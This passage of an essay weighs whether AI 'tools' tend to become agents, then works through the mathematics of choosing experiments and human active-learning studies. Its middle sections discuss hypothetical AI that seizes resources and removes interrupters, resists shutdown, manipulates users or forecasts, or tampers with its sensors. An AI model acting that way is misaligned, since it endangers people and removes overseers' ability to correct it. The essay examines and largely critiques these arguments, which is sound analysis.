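This is correct, but it compares the best possible agent with the best possible tool, and training may not find either one. Gwern himself says the agent needs enough data to learn when not to act, and a long enough horizon for exploration to improve its results.

Both conditions can fail. Suppose a crop system's plain answer is right 60 percent of the time, and making the system an agent adds nine procedures that are each right half the time. Training tries each of the ten procedures four times and keeps the one with the best record. There is a 44 percent chance that at least one of the nine worse procedures is right all four times, against 13 percent for the plain answer. The agent could easily end up less accurate than the original system. Thousands of trials would fix this, but the agronomist has one question and a few weeks before the farmers replant.

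Since *A* contains *T*, the worst agent is also at least as bad as the worst tool. The proof gives no reason to expect good behaviour from an agent only partly shaped by training. A larger set of actions includes more ways to do harm, such as ploughing up the last failed field.

Another problem is that the proof assumes a tool that only gives its best guess on a static dataset, as Gwern describes it. Karnofsky's tool also recommends what data to collect, and a person collects it. Together, the tool and the agronomist can carry out every investigation that an agent could, only more slowly. The agent's only advantage over that pair is speed, so the case for agents then depends on the economic argument. The argument from intelligence regains its force where choices come too fast or are too numerous for a person to make, as in millions of practice games of Go.

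The last difficulty is that the list of "actions" is so broad. Attention inside a network is a calculation that assigns weights to parts of the input, which might count as ranking steps in a very thin sense. An image classifier with attention still only outputs a label, and Karnofsky would call it a tool. If attention makes a system an agent, then the finding that networks with attention do better shows that sophisticated tools outperform crude ones, but not that anyone has to let a system act on the world.

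Gwern also stretches the word "agent" when he doubts that Google Maps is a tool. Google presumably tests versions of it on users to increase usage and advertising revenue, and drivers' choices alter the road traffic that the program then measures. He suggests calling it a "secret agent" with a hidden reward. If so, the goal is Google's, and the company pursues it through testing, while the route planner still only ranks routes.

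### Barak's reply and the record since 2016

In a reply to Gwern, the computer scientist Boaz Barak accepts that people will build useful agents and does not insist on a human in every loop. But he argues that it is hard to find a better way to turn computation into intelligence than training a very large model to predict static data. He described GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, as a forklift with a light adapter. Training it to predict the next word took 99.9 percent of the computation used to build it, and the remainder turned it into a useful chatbot. On this view, tools and agents specialise, but both get most of their intelligence from a non-agentic model.

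The history since 2016 supports Gwern on one point and Barak on another. Gwern's main example at the time was AlphaGo, the Go program that beat the champion Lee Sedol. It first learned to predict human moves, which made it about as good as a professional, and then became superhuman by playing against itself. The large language models that followed got most of their ability from predicting text, as Barak says. Gwern remarked that he had thought the idea of agency arising within a tool was mostly theoretical until he saw how well GPT-3, trained only on prediction, could imitate agents.

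The market has moved toward agents, as Gwern expected. In 2023 the forum post *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?* asked who had been right. One commenter credited Karnofsky with foreseeing systems like ChatGPT but thought Gwern was more right overall, because developers were turning those systems into agents as fast as they could. *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, another part of Yudkowsky and Soares's online supplement, cites 2025 announcements by OpenAI, Microsoft and Google that they were building or selling agents. Genewein and colleagues cite a 2026 project that translated a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks.

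This record doesn't show which part of such a system accounts for its ability. The 99.9 percent figure is for one early chatbot, and a share of computation is a poor measure of importance. AlphaGo would have remained at professional level without self-play, however much computation had gone into imitating people. Genewein and colleagues also report that models now improve by using more computation when they answer, which is one of Gwern's internal choices, though they say the gains level off fairly quickly. They expect that training on data from a system's own interactions could make up for a shortage of good human data.

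Training on static data may also limit how well a model can answer unsettled questions. Alexander Lerchner hypothesizes that a model trained on as much text as today's models, but with only pre-Newtonian science in it, would probably not reason its way to general relativity, because it would lack concepts such as calculus and universal gravitation. He thinks that finding new concepts requires contact with the physical world. If he is right, a tool like Barak's forklift can work with whatever people have already put into words, but someone still has to run the experiments, and a person could do that on the tool's advice.

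### From wanting an answer to wanting resources

Gwern's arguments, even where they succeed, concern choices made to answer a question. Others argue that such choices lead to further goals. In the usual example, a machine told to settle the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, seizes the planet's resources to build computers. LessWrong's oracle, which turns its surroundings into computing hardware, is a similar case.

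The philosopher Nick Bostrom described the mechanism in *Superintelligence*, in a passage that Gwern quotes. A programmer specifies what counts as a solution and leaves the program to search for one. A sophisticated program plans its own search, including which areas to explore, what data to gather and how to use its computers. It looks for the plan most likely to succeed in the time available. That plan might start with acquiring more computers and removing anyone who could interrupt the search.

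The tendency to seek more computation already exists in a limited form. Gwern notes that if engineers train a network only to minimise error, and let it decide how long to compute, it will spend as long as possible on every problem. They therefore penalise each extra step, and the network learns to stop once the answer is good enough. The network need not represent computers or want anything for this tendency to arise, because its success criterion is enough to produce it. But it can only use the steps available to it, since it cannot request a second computer.

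The Riemann machine has a much wider range of options. Each step in an ordinary proof search is an inference, so the search cannot include seizing a data centre. Bostrom's plan appears only if the system also searches over ways to manage its search, and knows that computers and possible interrupters exist. A language model that has read about both and can send messages or write programs meets the second condition and may meet the first. On this argument, such a system would then hold a plan that it might defend against people. It would seek control of resources only as a means of settling the conjecture, but people who got in the way could still be harmed. Karnofsky complained that a standard source for such arguments, a 2008 paper by Omohundro, defines AI as having goals that it pursues by acting in the world, which assumes what he disputed.

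Stuart Armstrong, one of the writers who defined the oracle, tried to make the argument without assuming that the system has a goal. In *Tools want to become agents*, he imagines asking a tool for the best plan to achieve something with the resources its user controls. The tool is one of those resources, perhaps the most powerful, so for almost any aim the best plan is to turn the tool into an agent with that aim. This need not be explicit in the plan, which could be a complicated scheme with the same effect or an arrangement in which people constantly consult the tool and always follow its advice.

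A commenter objected that a tool told to do a finite task and then stop would have no reason to create an agent that doesn't stop. Armstrong answered that a tool told to propose something and then halt can do exactly that, and its proposal may still make it an agent. He claimed the result only for a toy setup, and said that showing how far it generalises would be a much longer project.

Armstrong's argument is partly right. If an agronomist asked a good planner how to find out why the crop failed, it might well recommend that she let it order tests directly, day and night. That is Gwern's economic argument, produced by the tool itself. But Armstrong also says that the tool is "motivated" to make people turn it into an agent, and this doesn't follow. A route planner that lists the motorway first is not motivated to get anyone onto the motorway. The tool has ranked plans by a criterion that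 the user supplied, and she can refuse the top one. Refusing becomes hard if the plan conceals what it does. Armstrong says the tool might deliberately mislead people in this way, depending on the preferences its programmers gave it, but this assumes that the tool has a goal, which the argument was supposed to avoid assuming.

### Long tasks and wanting

In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, Soares argues that systems able to complete long tasks will tend to have goals, because such tasks require persistence in the face of obstacles, which he counts as "wanting" whatever happens inside the system. He notes that nobody would say a blender wants to blend apples, but people might start to if it spat out an orange, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in. He concludes that a system persistent enough to finish long projects will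 treat people who try to shut it down as another obstacle.

The crop system would qualify as wanting its answer, because it picks another field if a farmer refuses access and requests a new sample if the laboratory loses one. The last step of the argument is doubtful. A system can work around a lost sample without treating cancellation as another obstacle, because cancellation withdraws the question. Training may or may not teach this difference. If training scores every cancelled run as a failure and the system can prevent cancellation, it will tend to learn to do so. If cancelled runs don't affect the score, training creates no such pressure.

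One commenter proposed another way to break the connection. Suppose an AI works on a six-month project, and a person reviews each hour of its work and rates how promising the steps look. Training then favours steps that the reviewer will approve, and pushes the AI much less towards the final result. The commenter admitted that this might perform worse than training on results, and that nobody knew by how much. Someone else doubted that design tasks, unlike tasks full of surprises, require wanting at all.

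Others pointed to companies, which complete long projects although most of their employees have no stake in the outcome. One reply was that desire is still present, spread among people who each want to satisfy a boss. On either view, the plan belongs to the organisation, and no single part of it needs to contain the whole plan.

One critic predicted that most agency in practice would come from the scaffold, which prompts a model to plan, criticise its plan, act and review, rather than from the model itself. He thought there was a 70 percent chance that by December 2025 AI would write novels that beat a random bookstore novel at least half the time in blind judgements. If that happened, he was 85 percent confident that models about as tool-like as GPT-4 could do it. A respondent objected that the disagreement was about the term "tool-like", which nobody knew how to measure.

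Soares's second claim, which he says he supports with even less argument, is that the system need not want what its trainers rewarded. Such a system could care about outcomes beyond the question. The claim depends on how training shapes a system, and the difficulty of long tasks does not establish it. A later review of his post listed ways that the danger might not follow even if the first claim is true. An AI might also want to act with integrity, strongly enough to override its project, or it might be persistent without resisting the people in charge.

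### Making the world easier to predict

Another argument concerns systems that only predict. Genewein and colleagues accept that great cognitive ability can in theory exist without agency, but add that an oracle that answers people over time in a persistent world is already an agent, and the texts it produces are its actions. If its goal is to minimise its *future* prediction error, it benefits from making the world more predictable and steering users towards easier questions. In *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008), Yudkowsky described a grotesque version of this, a universe full of tiny users asking tiny questions.

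Suppose a farmer acts on the system's forecast for his field. If it gives a 95 percent chance of failure, he stops watering, and the field fails with a probability of 95 percent. If it gives 30 percent, he keeps watering, and the probability is 30 percent. Both forecasts are accurate, given how he responds. If the system is penalised by the square of its error, its expected penalty for an accurate forecast *q* is *q*(1 − *q*), or 0.0475 for the first forecast and 0.21 for the second. The system therefore has an incentive to give the forecast that makes the crop more likely to fail. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) treats this problem in general and proposes scoring methods that limit how much a forecaster gains by influencing the outcome.

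Whether a real system would learn to do this depends on how people train it. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) considers the objection that ordinary training never passes a signal through the prediction's effect on the world, and answers that developers might come to use other methods. Some developers already reward later effects. Gwern reports that YouTube replaced a recommender that predicted the next video with one that took account of what its recommendations led to. The lead researcher said in 2019 that the new system could "lead the users toward a different state". *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), however, replies that training on a fixed dataset gives no reward for influencing later data.

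Armstrong and O'Rorke's design in *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) separates accuracy from influence more directly. At occasional, random times, the system hides the oracle's answer from everyone, and an automated judge scores it against what later happens. The oracle earns a reward only on those occasions, so it has an incentive to be accurate but none to manipulate readers. The method needs questions whose answers eventually become measurable without anyone having used the oracle's reply. The question about the farmer's field would qualify, but the one about the cause of last season's failure might not. Still, the design shows that the incentive to steer the world comes from basing a system's reward on errors that its own answers can change, not from demanding accuracy alone.

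A goal of learning has the opposite effect from a goal of predicting well. Genewein and colleagues, who include Laurent Orseau, describe his proposed knowledge-seeking agent, which chooses the actions it expects to reduce its uncertainty about its environment the most. An agent that maximises a reward signal might tamper with its own sensors to receive the maximum for ever, whereas a knowledge-seeker would have no reason to continue once it understood how the tampering worked. They also expect a knowledge-seeker to avoid irreversible changes, and to cooperate, because sharing knowledge doesn't use it up.

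Such an agent has a goal in the strongest sense. It favours states of the world in which it has learned more, so it would keep investigating beyond the agronomist's question. Information gain also doesn't measure the harm an experiment does to other people. Spreading the fungus to a healthy field, which would recover by next season, might be the most informative test available.

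## What the mathematics of choosing questions shows

The argument for agents assumes that a system gains a lot by choosing what to look at. For some problems one can calculate the gain exactly, and it ranges from nothing to a factor of fifty thousand. Its size depends on which questions the system may ask, whether it can see each answer before choosing the next question, and whether the questions are useful individually or only in combination.

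### Measuring what a test is worth

Ranking tests requires a measure of how much each one can be expected to help. The usual measure starts from entropy, which quantifies uncertainty. If the possible answers θ have probabilities p(θ), their entropy in bits is

H[p(θ)] = −Σ p(θ) log₂ p(θ).

A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit. The agronomist who gives bad seed a 40 percent chance, bad water 40 percent and disease 20 percent has 1.52 bits of uncertainty. The expected information gain of a test ξ, averaged over its possible results y, is the expected drop in this number:

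EIG(ξ) = H[p(θ)] − E_y( H[p(θ | y, ξ)] ).

A perfectly reliable test for bad water has a 40 percent chance of coming back positive, which would leave no uncertainty. A negative result would leave seed at two thirds and disease at one third, or 0.92 bits of uncertainty. On average 0.55 bits remain, so the gain is 0.97 bits. An equally reliable disease test gives 0.72 bits, so the water test should come first.

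*Bayesian Adaptive Exploration* traces expected information gain to the statistician Dennis Lindley, who proposed it in 1956 for experimenters who want only to gain knowledge. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) derives the same quantity from scoring forecasts. An experimenter forecasts the answer before the test and again after it, and her score is the logarithm of the probability she gave to the true answer. The expected improvement in her score is the expected information gain.

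Rainforth, Foster and colleagues (2023) point out in *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* that defining the gain requires only a process that simulates answers and test results together. A predictor could therefore supply every number in the formula, and a short program could rank the tests. But the ranking is only as good as the predictions. If the agronomist's model leaves out weedkiller drifting over from a neighbour's field, the ability to detect it won't count in any test's favour. Rainforth and colleagues accept that simpler rules of thumb may work better where nobody can build an accurate model.

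### Waiting for the result

Suppose salt is leaking into a canal at one unknown point, so all the water downstream of the leak is salty and all the water upstream is clean. The canal is about ten and a half kilometres long, and the agronomist wants to find the leak to the nearest centimetre. If the leak is equally likely to be at any of the 1,048,576 (2²⁰) possible positions, there are 20 bits of uncertainty. Each water sample answers the question "is the leak further downstream than this point?"

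She needs twenty samples if she can test each one before taking the next. She samples the middle of the canal to find out which half has the leak, then the middle of that half, and so on, gaining one bit of information from each sample. If she has to take all her samples on a single trip, she needs 1,048,575. Moving the leak by one centimetre changes the result of exactly one possible sample, so leaving out any sample would leave two positions she couldn't tell apart. Twenty evenly spaced samples from one trip would narrow the leak down only to a stretch of about 500 metres, a gain of 4.4 bits.

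Between these extremes, she could make two trips and take 1,023 samples on each, locating the leak first to within about ten metres and then to the centimetre. Four trips of 31 samples, 124 in total, would locate it just as precisely. If each trip takes a week and the farmers replant in a month, those 124 samples would be much more useful to her than twenty samples spread over twenty weeks.

Golovin and Krause (2010) prove the general version in *Adaptive Submodularity*. For problems like the canal, the number of questions needed grows in proportion to the number of positions if the list is fixed in advance, but only with the logarithm of that number if each question can depend on earlier answers. A fixed list containing a quarter of all possible questions has at most a 50% chance of finding the right position.

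This advantage comes from the type of question as much as from the waiting. Imagine a supplier with 1,048,576 bags of seed, exactly one of them contaminated, and a laboratory test that can detect a pinch from the bad bag in any mixture. The supplier numbers the bags from zero and writes each number as twenty binary digits. For each digit, he mixes a pinch from every bag that has a 1 in that place. He can send all twenty mixtures to the laboratory on the same day. Writing 1 for each positive result and 0 for each negative gives the number of the bad bag in binary. With eight bags, three mixtures are enough: one from bags 4, 5, 6 and 7, one from bags 2, 3, 6 and 7, and one from bags 1, 3, 5 and 7. If only the first and third are positive, the bad bag is number 5.

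Finding the bag with certainty takes at least twenty tests, even if each test is chosen using the earlier results, because nineteen yes/no results have only 524,288 possible combinations. Waiting for results therefore doesn't reduce the number of tests needed here.

If the laboratory refuses mixtures and tests one bag at a time, the search is slow with any strategy. A fixed list needs 1,048,575 tests to be sure of finding the bag. An adaptive search can stop as soon as it finds the bag, which takes about 524,000 tests on average. All three problems start with 20 bits of uncertainty and one thing to find, but adapting cuts the work by a factor of about 52,000 in the canal problem and about two with single bags, and doesn't reduce it with mixtures.

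Which questions a machine may ask often depends on who or what has to answer them. *Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2010) describes a 1992 experiment in which a neural network generated images of handwritten characters for people to label. Many were hybrids with no recognisable symbol. The "robot scientist" of Ross King and his colleagues avoided this problem because it got its answers from laboratory experiments. It combined yeast mutants with growth media it devised and observed whether the yeast thrived. Its method of choosing experiments cost a third as much in materials as simply running the cheapest experiment, and a hundredth as much as choosing at random.

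### Tests that are worthless alone

In the canal case, the best next sample was always the one with the largest gain on its own. Choosing each sample this way is one-step choice. Look-ahead choice instead scores whole sequences of tests, and a small example shows why that can matter.

There is an even chance that a field's soil is acid and, independently, an even chance that its farmer has spread lime. The crop fails if exactly one of these is true and survives otherwise. Acid soil without lime stunts it, and lime on soil that isn't acid locks up nutrients, but lime on acid soil corrects the problem. An agronomist wants to predict whether the crop will fail, and she can run two of three tests. A soil test shows whether the ground is acid, the farmer's receipts show whether he spread lime, and a leaf test predicts the outcome directly but is right only 60 percent of the time.

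| Tests | Expected information gain | Accuracy of the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Soil | 0 bits | 50% |
| Receipts | 0 bits | 50% |
| Leaf | 0.03 bits | 60% |
| Leaf and soil | 0.03 bits | 60% |
| Leaf and receipts | 0.03 bits | 60% |
| Soil and receipts | 1 bit | 100% |

If she looks only one step ahead, she picks the leaf test, because it is the only one with any value on its own. Each of the other two still has no value by itself, because knowing one factor without the other doesn't change the odds, so she finishes at 60 percent. Scoring the tests in pairs shows that the soil and the receipts together settle the question.

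This example requires no waiting, because she could order the soil test and request the receipts on the same morning. The canal needed twenty rounds of waiting but no looking ahead. A problem can therefore need either one without the other, though people who say that hard questions need "planning" often conflate them.

Looking ahead also doesn't require keeping a plan. Suppose the agronomist orders the soil test because she has worked out that the pair is best, and then forgets why. When the result comes back, she recalculates with one test left and asks for the receipts because they would now provide a full bit of information. Golovin and Krause define a policy as a function from the results so far to the next test, and the best policy always has this form. A chooser with a complete record of its results can therefore discard its plan after every step and lose only the computing time needed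 to work it out again.

The Python program below runs the three examples and prints the figures in the table. It confirms that halving always finds the leak in twenty samples and that the twenty mixtures give every bag a different pattern.

```python
from itertools import combinations, product
from math import log2

N = 2**20

def samples_needed(leak):              # the canal
    low, high, count = 0, N - 1, 0
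    while low < high:
        middle = (low + high) // 2
        count += 1
        if leak > middle:
            low = middle + 1
        else:
            high = middle
    return count

print(max(samples_needed(x) for x in range(N)))

def positive_mixtures(bag):            # the seed bags
    return sum(1 << d for d in range(20) if bag >> d & 1)

print(len({positive_mixtures(b) for b in range(N)}) == N)

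tests = {"soil": lambda acid, lime, ok: acid,       # the limed field
         "receipts": lambda acid, lime, ok: lime,
         "leaf": lambda acid, lime, ok: acid ^ lime ^ 1 ^ ok}

for size in (1, 2):
    for chosen in combinations(tests, size):
        table = {}
        for acid, lime, ok in product((0, 1), repeat=3):
            seen = tuple(tests[t](acid, lime, ok) for t in chosen)
            row = table.setdefault(seen, {0: 0, 1: 0})
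            row[acid ^ lime] += 0.25 * (0.6 if ok else 0.4)
        gain = sum(p * log2(2 * p / sum(row.values()))
                   for row in table.values() for p in row.values() if p)
        accuracy = sum(max(row.values()) for row in table.values())
        print(chosen, round(gain, 2), round(accuracy, 2))
```

### Learning a rule from examples

Active learning was one of Gwern's reasons for expecting agents to win. Its best case has the same structure as the canal problem. A learner has to find the point on a line where the labels switch from 0 to 1. If it receives *n* labelled points at random, the gap around the switch, and therefore its error, shrinks roughly as 1/*n*. If it chooses the midpoint of the gap each time, each label halves the gap, and the error shrinks as 2⁻ⁿ. A hundred random labels leave an error of around 1 percent, while ten chosen ones leave about 0.1 percent.

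Settles calls this a toy task, since it is one-dimensional and free of noise. Some richer problems also allow the exponential saving. For rules of complexity *d* and a tolerated error ε, a 1997 analysis he describes reduces the number of labels from about *d*/ε to about *d* log(1/ε), as long as the learner's prior assumptions are right. But a learner that has to find a straight line dividing points in a plane, or its equivalent in more dimensions, may in the worst case need about 1/ε labels even when it chooses them, which is no saving. In the bad cases, nearly every point has the same label, so the learner has to find a rare exception by chance before it can start narrowing down the boundary.

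Noise also weakens the result. If each canal sample has a 5 percent chance of giving the wrong reading, all twenty are right only 36 percent of the time, and one early error sends the search permanently into the wrong half. Settles reports methods that tolerate noise and sometimes keep much of the reduction in samples. But as of 2010, most of the positive theorems relied on algorithms too slow or too specialised for practical use. Golovin and Krause add that chosen examples are not a representative sample, so a careless active learner can need more labels than a passive one.

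Ordinary gains are worth having but much smaller than in the canal example. In one of Settles's illustrations, a program learned to separate newsgroup posts about baseball from posts about hockey. After thirty labels, it was 81 percent accurate if it had picked the posts it was least sure of and 73 percent accurate if the posts had been picked at random. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* mentions gains of 50 percent or more from moving samples towards the quantities that are hardest to estimate.

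### When the best next test is good enough

One-step choice failed in the limed field, but it works well on a large class of problems, which Golovin and Krause describe with two conditions. The value of the evidence must be *adaptive monotone*, meaning that another test never lowers it on average. It must also be *adaptive submodular*, a form of diminishing returns in which a test's expected benefit never rises as other results come in. If both hold, one-step choice achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent, of the value that the best possible policy gets from the same number of tests.

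The best policy uses *k* tests to close the whole gap between what the chooser has now and the best achievable value. Since no test is worth more later than it is now, at least one available test must close at least 1/*k* of the gap immediately, and one-step choice takes a test at least that good. After *k* rounds the remaining gap is at most (1 − 1/*k*)ᵏ of the original, which is always less than 1/e, so one-step choice closes more than 63 percent of the original gap. If the one-step chooser runs twice as many tests as the best policy, the guarantee rises to 86 percent, and with three times as many it rises to 95.

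In the limed field, the best pair of tests gains one bit, while choosing one step at a time gains 0.03 bits. That is well below the guarantee, so one of the conditions must fail. Diminishing returns fails, because the soil test provides no information at first but a full bit once the receipts are in.

Information gain does have diminishing returns when the test results are independent of one another given the thing to be learned. Several thermometers in one field, each with its own random error, meet this condition. The soil and the receipts don't, because among failing fields the acid ones are always the unlimed ones. For problems that meet the condition, Krause and Guestrin (2012), in *Near-optimal Nonmyopic Value of Information in Graphical Models*, give an efficient way to choose a fixed set of observations that comes arbitrarily close to the 63 percent guarantee. They also prove that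 no efficient method can guarantee more unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. According to *Sequential Information Maximization* (2015), one-step choice is still near-optimal with noisy tests if the results remain distinguishable enough, but too much noise can make it pick uninformative tests.

The chooser also has to rank tests by how well they answer the question being asked. A natural rule is to run whichever test is expected to rule out the most explanations. This rule is provably close to optimal when the aim is to identify the one true explanation from noise-free tests. Golovin, Krause and Ray (2010), in *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations*, show that it can do very badly when the question is narrower. If there are a hundred equally likely causes, each with its own test, and a client only wants to know whether the water was to blame, one test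 of the water is enough. But every test rules out the same expected number of causes, so the rule doesn't favour the water test and may take about fifty tests to reach it.

Ranking tests by what they reveal about the client's question fixes this case, but it can undervalue tests that are informative only in combination, as in the limed field. Golovin and colleagues construct examples with *n* possible explanations in which following this ranking costs on the order of *n*/log *n* times as much as the best policy. Their own rule considers every pair of situations that would give different answers to the client's question, weights the pairs by probability, and prefers the test expected to break up the most weight. By this measure, the soil test in the limed field breaks up 75 percent of the weight, although it leaves the chance of failure at one half.

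The rule still makes the wrong choice there, because the leaf test scores 76 percent. With a budget of two tests, it would take the leaf test first and finish at 60 percent, as before. The guarantee from Golovin and colleagues covers the expected cost of reaching certainty, which is at most 2 ln(1/*p*) + 1 times the lowest possible, where *p* is the probability of the least likely situation. The rule would need three tests to reach certainty about the limed field, when two would be enough. In an experiment on choosing questions to find out which of several economic theories best describes how a person handles risk, a faster version of the rule usually beat plain information gain.

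### The cost of looking ahead

Looking further ahead is the obvious remedy for problems like the limed field, but the work grows very quickly. Suppose there are twenty yes/no tests and the budget covers ten. One-step choice requires calculating 155 scores in all: twenty for the first test, nineteen for the next, and so on. Following every possible choice and result down to the tenth test requires calculating about 343 trillion. Clever programs avoid much of this work, for example by using the fact that the order of two tests often doesn't matter.

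Finding the best questions is computationally hard in general. *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models* gives efficient methods for finding the best observations when the unknown quantities form a chain, such as the state of one field on successive days. For networks that branch, even without loops, it proves that the problem is NP^PP-hard, which places it among problems thought to be much harder than the ordinary hard problems of computer science. Golovin and Krause prove a stronger result for problems without diminishing returns, using the example of a treasure hunt in which the results of certain groups of tests jointly encode where the treasure is. Under a standard assumption of complexity theory, no efficient method can guarantee a policy close to the best one, and the shortfall can grow almost as fast as the number of tests.

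These limits apply to people, tools and agents alike. According to step 3 of the argument for goals, choosing well means choosing each step by its expected contribution to the answer. In problems like the treasure hunt, nobody can do this well with reasonable effort, so an inquirer who solves one was either lucky or knew something about how the clues fit together.

Even one-step scores can take a lot of computation. Unless there are few possible results, calculating an expected information gain means averaging over simulated results and running a further simulation for each one to estimate its probability. Rainforth and colleagues report that cutting the mean squared error tenfold takes about 32 times as much computation with the standard method, compared with ten times for ordinary averaging. *Fully Bayesian Sequential Design for Heteroscedastic Stochastic Simulations* (2025) looks only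 one observation ahead, yet part of its computation grows with the square of the number of candidate places to observe. It recommends the method when each observation takes more resources than the calculation, and for up to a few thousand candidate places.

Work on longer horizons continues. *Constrained Bayesian Experimental Design via Online Planning* (2026) covers planning during an experiment when there are constraints on what the experiment may do, and *Optimal Stopping for Sequential Bayesian Experimental Design* (2025) covers when to stop. Both cite methods that grew out of deep adaptive design. In these methods, engineers train a neural network on many simulated experiments before any real one starts, rewarding it for the information gained over the whole sequence of tests. The trained network takes in the results so far and outputs the next test almost at once.

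The looking ahead happens during training, when a procedure scores whole sequences of tests. In use, the network takes a record of results and outputs a test. It doesn't need to score anything or keep a plan, though something like a plan could form inside it. A system can therefore behave as if it looks ahead when the only explicit goal involved is a success criterion that its trainers applied beforehand.

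### Questions that records cannot settle

So far, the choices have been about what to observe. For some questions about causes, observation isn't enough, however many fields the agronomist looks at, unless she also makes assumptions that she can't check against the records.

In a very large set of records, half the fields were sprayed with a fungicide. The crop failed on 80 percent of the sprayed fields and 20 percent of the others. One explanation is that the spray damages the crop. Another is that the spray does nothing, but farmers spray exactly the half of the fields that have damp ground, where crops fail 80 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent on dry ground. Both explanations predict every number in the records, so the expected information gain about which is correct from another million such records is zero. But if nobody sprayed, failures would drop to 20 percent under the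 first explanation and stay at 50 percent under the second.

Now suppose the agronomist tosses a coin for each field and the farmer sprays only on heads. The toss is unrelated to the damp. If the spray is harmful, 80 percent of the sprayed fields and 20 percent of the unsprayed ones should fail. If it is harmless, half of each group should fail. Starting from even odds, each field provides about 0.07 bits of information. Testing all forty fields in the district this way would identify the right explanation at least 93 percent of the time.

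The agronomist can also replace the coin toss with assumptions. If she assumes that farmers' decisions to spray depend on nothing that affects the crop, she can conclude from the original records that the spray is harmful. If she has measured the damp, and some farmers sprayed dry ground while others left damp ground unsprayed, she can compare sprayed and unsprayed fields that were equally damp, provided she assumes that nothing unmeasured affects both the decision to spray and the crop. But she cannot find out whether these assumptions are true by collecting more records of the same kind.

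So some questions require somebody to act on the world, but that doesn't mean the system answering them must be an agent. The agronomist can toss all forty coins in advance, which makes this a fixed design, and tossing a coin involves no ranking. A tool could recommend the experiment and analyse the results while the farmers do the spraying. The person who intervenes may not even need to be trying to answer the question. If the government had handed out free fungicide by lottery, for reasons of fairness, a system with access to the records could use them in much the same way, because the lottery would have assigned the fungicide at random, as the coin does.

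### The question comes from outside

For every calculation in this section, someone must first supply a question and a way of scoring answers to it. Lindley's measure suits an experimenter who only wants to know. Rainforth and colleagues note that the same framework works with other measures of a result's usefulness. If the agronomist's employer scored results by next year's profit instead of information, the procedure would stay the same but might recommend different tests. Golovin and Krause let each test have a cost and rank tests by benefit per unit of cost. Harm to a neighbour's field lowers a test's rank only if someone enters it as a cost.

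The results also hold no matter who or what chooses the questions. The procedure for the canal is to sample the middle of the stretch that remains, keep the half with the leak, and repeat. A program could follow it, and so could a labourer who had never heard of the crop failure. He would find the leak in twenty samples whether or not he cared about the farmers.

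## Experiments on whether the learner must choose its own evidence

The labourer who samples the canal could leave it to someone else to work out where the leak is. For an ideal learner, it doesn't matter who chose the tests. Suppose the learner starts with a probability P(θ) for each possible answer θ, then sees tests x₁, x₂, … and their results y₁, y₂, …. If the chooser knew nothing about the answer beyond the earlier results, then

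P(θ | tests and results) ∝ P(θ) × P(y₁ | θ, x₁) × P(y₂ | θ, x₂) × …

The chooser's reasons for picking each test are the same whatever θ is, so they cancel out of the calculation.

Real learners may fall short of this ideal. If a person or a neural network learns much less from evidence that someone else picked, then an agronomist who does the inquiring and leaves the answering to a tool will get worse answers, which would be a reason to let the tool do the inquiring too. Psychologists have tested whether people learn less this way, and computer scientists have tested a version of the question on machines.

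### The yoked design

A yoked experiment uses pairs of learners. One chooses what to see, and the other receives the same data in the same order. Any difference in what they learn must come from the choosing, or from something that goes with it, such as closer attention. In 1963, Held and Hein coupled the movements of two kittens so that one steered and both received the same stream of images. Only the one that steered developed adequate vision.

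Markant and Gureckis (2014), in *Is it better to select or to receive?*, consider two reasons why choosing examples might help people learn. Choosing might make them more motivated and attentive, or it might let them test whatever hypothesis they hold at that moment, so that the examples suit the chooser better than they would suit anyone else. Using models in which people test hypotheses in sequence, Markant and Gureckis show that people can learn more from examples they choose this way than from examples they are given or from watching another person choose.

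The task uses imaginary television antennas. Each antenna is a circle with a line through its centre, and it receives channel 1 or channel 2 depending on the circle's size, the line's angle, or both. Suppose a student suspects that size decides the channel. She keeps the angle fixed and tries different sizes until she has nearly found the point where the channel switches. Her yoked partner, who sees the same examples she chose, suspects the angle. He sees antennas with the same angle receive different channels, so he learns that his idea is wrong. But by the time he starts thinking about size, he has already seen most of the useful examples. An ideal learner would have kept both hypotheses in mind throughout and used every example.

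*Category Learning Through Active Sampling* (Markant and Gureckis, 2010) describes an earlier version of the experiment, with 180 students in six groups of thirty. Half had to learn an easy rule, based on size alone or angle alone, and half a harder rule that combined the two. Within each half, one group designed its own antennas and then saw which channel they received, a second saw random examples, and a third saw the examples that members of the first group had designed. Each student saw 128 examples, with a test after every sixteen.

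For both rules, the students who designed their own antennas classified new ones more accurately than their yoked partners or the students who saw random examples. The reported test statistics imply a lead of about one standard deviation over the yoked partners and about 0.7 over the students who saw random examples. The yoked partners did no better than the students who saw random examples. On the harder rule, the students who designed their own antennas averaged only 75 percent, about what someone would score by using size alone or angle alone.

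### Why the partners lag

The most informative antennas are close to the boundary between the two channels. Students who designed more of these did better on the tests, but their partners, who saw the same antennas, did not. For the easy rule, partners who saw the best examples were, if anything, among the worst performers. This is hard to explain by motivation alone, since a somewhat bored learner should still learn more from good examples than from poor ones.

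Markant and Gureckis also estimated where each student believed the boundary was. The choosers' examples were closer to their own believed boundaries than to their partners'. In every group, including the partners, students whose examples were closer to their believed boundary were more accurate. This supports the idea that evidence has to fit the learner's hypothesis, but it is only a correlation. Many of the examples would also be close to the believed boundary of a partner who had already worked out the true one.

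The main result has held up in later experiments. In *When does passive learning improve the effectiveness of active learning?*, MacDonald and Frank (2016) recruited 52 people online to learn the easy rule. Those who chose their examples led those who saw random ones by 0.73 standard deviations, compared with 0.47 in the 2014 study. In a further experiment with yoked partners, people who chose their examples did better than both the random and yoked groups on both rules, including the harder one, for which the 2014 study had, by MacDonald and Frank's account, found no advantage. FORRT's atlas of replications lists one replication of the 2014 study, from a collection of student projects, and records it as successful.

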